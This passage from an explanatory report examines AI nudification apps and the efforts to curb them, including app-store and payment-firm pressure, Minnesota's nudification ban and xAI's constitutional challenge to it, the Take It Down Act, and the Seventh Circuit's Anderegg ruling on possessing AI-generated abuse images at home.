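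The 64 apps found in January had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, and the stores take up to 30% of such payments. Apple's and Google's share was at most about $35 million, and much of that probably had nothing to do with nudification, because many of the apps are general photo editors or face-swapping tools that lack a working filter. The maker of one, a dressing-up app with more than 10 million downloads, agreed that the app should not produce nude images and released a stronger filter for the Android version.

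Apps built for nudification are harder to keep out. Apple told the group in September that some developers submit a harmless app for approval and reveal the nudification feature later. After Apple removed one such app in August, the group found advertisements for nine others that had different names but the same design and templates. One was presented as a travel photo maker and another as an earring design tool.

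An app that the group tested in April also shows how a provider's safeguards can weaken when another company licenses its model. The app warned users that xAI might process their pictures, then generated a topless image of the woman in the test photograph. Grok's own app refused to undress women in the same investigation. The Tokyo-based developer said he had not known that Grok could produce such content and that he had tightened the app's moderation settings. If those settings explain why the two apps responded differently, xAI was letting developers who license its model decide how much to protect the people in the photographs.

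### What happens after a shutdown

There is little good evidence on whether shutdowns reduce the number of images people make. Researchers have mostly counted sites, visits and advertisements. No published study seems to have tracked how many of a site's customers stop or go elsewhere after it closes.

Indicator's count of visits to ten leading sites is the closest thing to a measurement. The sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, even though San Francisco announced its first closures, Meta sued Joy Timeline and the attorneys general sent their letters during those months.

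The closures may still have reduced traffic, which might have risen much more without them if interest in nudification was growing quickly. For example, if traffic would otherwise have grown by 20%, a rise of only 4% would mean that the closures had cut it by about 13%. Nobody knows how much it would have grown without the closures, and a list of the leading sites can leave out losses among smaller ones.

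Other evidence shows that operators adapt, but not how many customers they keep. Graphika monitored nudification services from August 2025 to March 2026, using web searches, source code and public advertising records. Its report *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* describes them as "tenacious and adaptive" despite regulation and moderation. The three services that returned to Australia under new owners also adapted.

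Pressure on developers sometimes also changes the product. In April, the Tech Transparency Project retested two of the apps it had tested in January. Neither would make nude images any more, though both still put women into bikinis. A developer that earns most of its money from ordinary photo editing has good reason to drop nudification, but a service that sells only nudification would have to close if it did.

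### Lawful adult material and due process

Critics of pressuring payment companies say it also cuts off lawful adult material. A few companies handle most card payments, so a business that loses access to them may have no alternative. It gets no hearing and may never learn which rule it broke. Payment firms earn little from any one adult business and risk a scandal by keeping it, so they have a strong incentive to drop lawful customers along with illegal ones.

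In July 2025, Collective Shout, the Australian group that later campaigned against Grok, was pressing payment companies over video games that depicted rape and incest. In response, the online games shop itch.io hid all its adult titles from search, including many that nobody had complained about, and said it had no time to warn their creators. The model-sharing website's card processor also objected to sexual AI material in general, most of which may have been lawful.

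Supporters of payment pressure can reply that nudification services are a much narrower target than pornography. A payment firm can ask whether a service turns ordinary photographs of real people into nudes without their consent, and an investigator can test that with a picture of someone who does not exist. Mantzarlis reported that in February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban on nudification tools because "this functionality serves no good purpose". One of them was Thorn, which says it rarely wants to ban a technology outright. If these organisations are right, payment firms could drop every specialist nudification site with almost no loss of lawful material.

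The reply is weaker for general photo apps, where people disagree about what counts as a violation. The Tech Transparency Project counted apps that put women into bikinis as well as those that made them nude. A lawyer for one face-swapping app on its January list said that Google had investigated the app and found that it fully complied with Google's rules. Another developer argued that swimwear is not sexual content.

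Payment firms could handle such cases more fairly by telling the developer what a test had found, allowing a short time to fix the problem and offering an appeal. Apple already does some of this when it tells developers to correct violations or face removal. A deadline of a few days would be reasonable for an app with a faulty filter, but a service that advertises nude images of schoolchildren should be cut off immediately, because every extra day could mean more victims.

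Government involvement makes the objection stronger in the United States, where the First Amendment limits what officials may do about speech but generally leaves private companies free to choose their customers. A payment firm that drops a site on its own initiative faces less legal risk than officials who threaten the firm until it does. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts warned the city's suit could lead to wider First Amendment challenges.

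## Free speech limits in the United States: Minnesota's nudification ban and the Anderegg case

The First Amendment limits legislatures and prosecutors as well as officials who pressure payment firms. In August 2026, Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of making abuse images on his own laptop, used it to defeat one of the four charges against him. In October, an appeals court agreed to halt enforcement of Minnesota's ban on nudification tools while it considers xAI's free-speech challenge.

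### What Minnesota's law forbids

Minnesota was the first US state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at the operators of these tools.

The ban prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting people use it to nudify a picture, or from nudifying one for them. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines nudifying as altering or generating an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person. Intimate parts include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to Gizmodo's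 *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*.

The law exempts services that require "technical skill", which it defines as substantial skill and judgement in shaping the output. This protects conventional photo-editing software, where the user does most of the editing. It is less clear whether the exemption covers open-weight models. Installing one may take skill, but the definition concerns shaping the output, and typing a request takes very little skill. A developer could also argue that it no longer controls a copy on someone else's computer, although the ban covers letting people download a tool.

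Minnesota's ban has no exception for adults who consent to the alteration. It also has no defence for a service that took all reasonable precautions, which the UK's nudification offence does include.

Minnesota's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The money goes into a state account for crime victims, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary by the state House's nonpartisan research staff. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order against the service. The law leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a company could still try to use it as a defence.

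### The survivors' campaign

On 19 February 2026, three women testified to a Minnesota House committee about a man they knew and trusted who had nudified their pictures. He had done the same to more than 80 women. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarises their testimony.

Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out that her husband's best friend of 20 years had targeted her. She stopped going to work because she did not know where the images were. Jessica Guistolise said the man had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to identify and notify the other women.

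All three were adults, but the committee also received evidence about children. In one case, tenth-grade girls told their school that boys in their class had made and circulated fake nude images of them. RAINN, which runs a national sexual assault hotline, submitted evidence on how easy the tools are to use and how hard the images are to remove.

Some of the state's evidence was weaker than it looked because its brief repeated the mistake of treating NCMEC's 440,000 AI-related reports as reports of AI-generated abuse images. The case for the law did not depend on this figure, but a state defending a restriction on speech needs accurate evidence of the harm.

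The House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 on 23 April, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *House Passes Legislation Banning AI ‘Nudification’ Features* (2026). The Senate passed it unanimously six days later, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May. Both parties accepted the testimony's description of the harm, but their support does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

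### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), he explained that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that it faced no immediate harm.

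Frank held a hearing in August and refused a longer-lasting order on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and expected to rule on them soon, because the state had asked him to dismiss the case. Whether he has since ruled is unconfirmed.

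xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, halted enforcement during the appeal. The court issued a single sentence and gave no reasons, according to Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*. It is unconfirmed whether the court has since decided the appeal.

MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the order as putting the law on hold. But xAI originally asked for protection only for itself. If the appeals court granted only that, Minnesota could still enforce the ban against other services. Victims might also be able to sue, because the attorney general is the only defendant in xAI's case.

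### The dispute over harm

Before suspending a law, a court considers how likely the challenger is to win and whether the challenger would suffer irreparable harm while the case is pending. The court weighs that harm against the harm of suspending the law, and considers the public interest.

xAI said that it could face huge penalties and that changing Grok would cost it money and users. TechSpot reports its calculation that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a court would impose the maximum penalty for every image.

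Minnesota replied that losing money is not irreparable harm and that xAI could adjust its tool. It said suspending the law would expose more women and children to abuse that nobody could undo. The state also cited an Eighth Circuit decision from earlier in 2026, which overturned an injunction because the lower court had presumed harm from a free-speech claim without checking whether there was any.

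That precedent makes the October order hard to interpret. The judges may have found a threat to xAI that Frank had missed, or they may have thought the company's free-speech claim especially strong. Courts at this stage consider the challenger's chance of winning, among other factors, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it is not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional.

### The dispute over breadth

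xAI's main argument is that the law is overbroad. To win on that ground, a challenger has to show that a law would restrict a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may lawfully restrict. A few awkward examples are not enough.

| xAI's objection | Minnesota's reply |
|---|---|
| The ban covers shirtless men and people in swimwear | The harm lies in exposing a part of the body that the person had chosen to cover in that picture |
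| It has no exception for political, artistic, educational or medical images | People can make such images with tools that require skill, and parody is not realistic enough to count |
| It covers images of people who consented | A consenting adult can pose for an ordinary photograph |
| It punishes providers that forbid nudification and enforce their rules | xAI knows how often users misuse Grok and has failed to stop them |
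| The state has less reason to ban images that nobody shares | The harm begins when the tool makes the image and shows it to the user |

Minnesota's reply about parody is weaker than it sounds. One of xAI's examples is a picture of the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers. The law's test is whether a reasonable person would believe the body belongs to the governor, and they might, even though they would know the match never took place. Minnesota's state courts could avoid the problem by reading the law more narrowly.

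The state's argument is stronger for sexual images of real children, which the Supreme Court has long allowed governments to ban. In its brief, Minnesota also argued that no AI-generated pornographic image of a child has First Amendment protection. That claim was too broad, as the Anderegg ruling confirmed 11 days later. The mistake makes little difference to the Minnesota case, because the ban covers only images of identifiable people.

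A ban limited to pictures of children would avoid most of xAI's examples, but it would not protect adults like the women who testified. A service would also have to judge a person's age from a photograph, so children who look older than they are could lose the law's protection.

The two sides also disagree about whether the law regulates speech. Minnesota says the law regulates a tool, and compares it to a federal law against devices that break copy protection on films and music. It adds that xAI cannot claim to defend its users' right to make these images when the company's own rules forbid them. xAI calls the law a "content-based ban" on speech and "the tools of visual expression".

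Whether the court sees the law as a rule about a tool or a rule about content could decide the case. If it is a rule about a tool, Minnesota must show that the law serves a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. If it is a rule about content, Minnesota must prove that nothing less restrictive would work as well. Either view is plausible, because the ban targets what a tool does but defines this by what the resulting picture shows.

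Minnesota also relies on a 2005 Supreme Court case against file-sharing companies, in which the Court observed that when huge numbers of people use a product to break the law, suing its distributor may be the only practical option. The case supports acting against the maker of a tool, but it doesn't support everything in Minnesota's law, because the file-sharing companies were liable for encouraging users to infringe copyright, whereas Minnesota can penalise a provider that never meant anyone to nudify a picture.

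xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which led to at least 244 arrests. The company cites these figures about Grok as proof that it enforces its rules, while Minnesota cites them as proof that Grok attracts abuse on a huge scale. As with OpenAI, the number of reports is not the number of abuse images that the model produced. If courts treat such reports as evidence against the companies that file them, those companies will have less reason to look for abuse.

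### Grok's restrictions in Minnesota and services abroad

xAI changed Grok in response to the law before any court had ruled on whether the law was constitutional. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and that moderation of image-editing requests from the state had risen by more than 10%.

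xAI's rules already forbade nudifying real people. If its safeguards had fully enforced those rules, there should have been little nudification left to disable. Some of the extra moderation may have covered swimwear and other pictures that only Minnesota's law forbids, and some may have caught abuse that xAI's filters had missed. The reported increase does not separate the two.

It is unconfirmed whether xAI lifted the restrictions after the October order. While they applied, a user in another state could still upload a Minnesotan's photograph. The law gives Minnesota courts jurisdiction when the victim lives there, so xAI might have been sued over the resulting image despite the restrictions.

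How nudification sites abroad responded is also unconfirmed. An anonymous operator had much less reason to comply than xAI, which had to explain its conduct to a federal judge.

Some foreign sites might block visitors from Minnesota, as Itai Tech blocked visitors from the UK. They would lose little traffic, since Minnesota has less than 2% of the US population. But Itai Tech acted after a regulator opened an investigation into it, and a law alone puts less pressure on an operator than an investigation does.

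Minnesota would probably also struggle to collect penalties abroad, as Ofcom has. The law does not mention payment firms, web hosts or internet providers, so the state has no explicit way to cut off a site that ignores the law. The advertising ban may be more useful, because it could apply to an American company that promotes a foreign site. A platform that carries someone else's advertisement might still claim protection under Section 230.

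### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts.

xAI cited the Act as a less restrictive way to deal with the problem. Minnesota replied that the Act helps only after someone has made an image, a victim or another person has found it, and a platform has received a request. Mallory Jones, whose account RAINN gave to the Minnesota committee, did not know for more than seven months that a man had posted fake images of her on several pornography sites. A 48-hour deadline does not help a victim during those months.

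The Act also does little about images that offenders keep private or trade in closed groups, because the victim may never learn that they exist.

The Act has an advantage over Minnesota's law because a removal request works whichever model made the image. Even if someone used an open-weight model on a private computer in another country, an American platform would still have to remove the picture if the victim reported it. The Act also leaves image generators free to produce lawful material, because it deals with individual pictures. False or mistaken requests can still lead platforms to remove lawful pictures.

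### The charges against Steven Anderegg

Neither law deals with images that show no real person. The federal government charged Anderegg over images of that kind.

In October 2023 Meta reported to NCMEC that an Instagram user had sent apparent AI-generated abuse images to a minor's account. Police linked the sender's account to Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home. The government alleges that he made the images with an open-weight model on his own laptop. Meta could report him only because he had allegedly sent some of the images through its service.

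Anderegg faced four charges under a 2003 federal law against obscene sexual images of minors: producing them, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. On 25 August 2026, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, a three-judge panel unanimously agreed with the trial judge.

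The government conceded that the charged images did not depict any actual child and that it could not link them to one, according to the full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The court assumed that the images were obscene, as the government alleged. Under American law, a work is obscene if an average person would find that it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

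### From Stanley to Free Speech Coalition

The result depends on four earlier Supreme Court rulings, which treat sexual images differently according to whether they are obscene, whether they show a real child and where a person keeps them.

| Case | Material | What the Supreme Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | Obscene films in a man's home | The government cannot punish someone for merely possessing them there |
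| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | Sexual images of real children, obscene or not | States may ban people from making and selling them |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | Sexual images of real children in a man's home | States may punish possession even there |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Sexual images of children who do not exist, whether or not they are obscene | Congress could not ban them in the same way as images of real children |

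The Court based its decision in *Stanley* on the privacy of the home and a person's freedom to read and watch what they choose there. The decision did not give people a right to make or sell obscene material.

In *Ferber* and *Osborne*, the Court was concerned with the children in the pictures. A photograph of abuse is a permanent record of a crime against a child, and its circulation harms that child again. The Court also accepted that banning possession could shrink the market that encourages people to abuse children, and it decided that these concerns outweighed the privacy of the home.

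In 1996, Congress extended the ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Court struck this down in *Free Speech Coalition* because making such an image need not involve abusing a child. Congress responded with the 2003 law, which applies whether or not the child exists, but only if the image is obscene.

These rulings did not settle Anderegg's case, because the images were obscene, showed no real child and were in his home. The Seventh Circuit first decided that *Stanley* applied, since that ruling protects possessing obscene material at home. It then asked whether the government had a reason to override that protection, as Ohio had in *Osborne*.

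### Why the government's arguments failed

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state or national borders, he had downloaded the model from the internet, and Congress may regulate interstate commerce. The court replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Tech Policy Press quotes the trial judge's warning that, on the government's view, "*Stanley* would be a dead letter". Almost everyone's computer contains parts from another state or country, so the argument would have left very little of the right to possess obscene material at home.

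The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material depicting adults. The appeals court disagreed because the Supreme Court had based *Stanley* on the privacy of the home, not on who appeared in the films.

The government then gave four reasons to override *Stanley*. The Supreme Court had rejected all of them in 2002:

- **Grooming.** Offenders may show the images to children to draw them into sexual activity. The Supreme Court said that the government cannot ban material for adults merely because a child might see it.
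- **Normalisation.** The images may encourage people to abuse children. The Court required a much stronger and more direct link to abuse than the government had shown.
- **The market for real abuse images.** The government said that banning artificial images would reduce demand for real ones. The Court thought it more likely that artificial images would replace real ones if buyers could not tell the difference, since few producers would risk prison to abuse a child unnecessarily.
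- **Proof.** Realistic artificial images make it harder to prove that a picture shows a real child. The Court said that the government cannot suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

*Stanley* protected even worthless material, so the government could not get around the earlier ruling by arguing that it needs a weaker reason to ban material under the 2003 law. That argument would rest on the 2003 law covering only material without serious value, whereas the law in *Free Speech Coalition* could have caught serious films and books.

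The Supreme Court had left the government a way to win on normalisation by presenting better evidence, but the Seventh Circuit noted that the government had repeated its old arguments instead. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. One federal study found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing abuse images had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. The two often go together, but the figure does not establish that the images cause the conduct. An earlier federal report concluded that viewing such images does not by itself cause people to commit sexual offences.

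The argument about proof has become much stronger since 2002, as the IWF's difficulty recognising AI-generated images shows. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged the change but said that only the Supreme Court could abandon its own precedent.

### What prosecutors can still charge

The ruling protects only the possession of these images at home. The child-protection group PACT explains in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that the ruling did not concern the charges of producing or distributing them. The table shows how federal law treats three kinds of image after the decision.

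| | Image of a real child | Obscene image of no real child | Non-obscene image of no real child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping it at home | A crime | Protected, under the Seventh Circuit's ruling | Protected |
| Making it | A crime | The charge against Anderegg remains | Protected |
| Distributing it | A crime | A crime | Protected |

Nudified photographs of real children belong in the first column. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on altered photographs, but it said in 2002 that they affect real children and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. The Anderegg ruling therefore does not cover the Tennessee teenagers' pictures, or models that imitate known victims.

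Anderegg still faces a production charge for images that he may have had a right to keep. A person could therefore break the law by generating an obscene image at home but commit no further crime by keeping it. The Seventh Circuit did not consider whether *Stanley* could also protect someone who makes an image and never shares it, and a future defendant is likely to raise that question.

The ruling gives the clearest protection to people who use downloaded models. If a hosted model produces an obscene image, the provider's servers send it to the user over the internet, and the Supreme Court has held that *Stanley* gives nobody a right to receive or transport obscene material. An image that someone generates and keeps on a laptop at home is not sent over the internet. The possession charge is therefore weakest for images made with downloaded models, which providers also have the least control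 over. The ruling leaves open whether an image in online storage counts as being at home.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Courts elsewhere may find it persuasive, but another appeals court could disagree. In the UK, possessing such an image is a crime wherever the person keeps it.

### The concurrence and the calls for Supreme Court review

Judge Lee, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. Judge Kolar joined the separate opinion, but Judge Pryor did not.

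Lee pointed out that two justices had anticipated the problem in 2002. Justice O'Connor expected technology to make it nearly impossible to enforce the ban on real abuse images. Justice Thomas suggested that the government might then be justified in restricting "some narrow category" of lawful images. Lee thought this might now be the case, and cited NCMEC's evidence about the burden on police.

Lee also raised an argument the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image models. If models need such images, demand for artificial material could increase demand for real abuse, which was the concern in *Osborne*.

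The dataset is weak evidence for this because its makers collected web images in bulk and were not looking for abuse. Kale and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a model may not need abuse images. Offenders who adapt models to known victims are a better example of demand for real images. Lee accepted that the evidence in Anderegg's case was not enough to settle the question.

PACT also wants the Supreme Court to revisit the 2002 decision. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices could not have imagined AI-generated abuse material on this scale and that the Court should at least reconsider its reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify the law on both obscenity and child pornography. Both wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

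The Court could allow a ban limited to images that people cannot distinguish from photographs. This would address the problem of proof without covering drawings or cartoons. But it would also punish people for private images that harmed no identifiable child, partly because investigators struggle to tell those images from real ones. The Court rejected that reasoning in 2002, so it would have to explain why better technology changes the principle as well as the practical difficulty.

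It is unconfirmed whether the government has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The normal deadline was 23 November 2026, but the Court can grant up to 60 more days, and a request for the Seventh Circuit to reconsider would have postponed it further. If the ruling stands, Anderegg can still go to trial on the other three charges.
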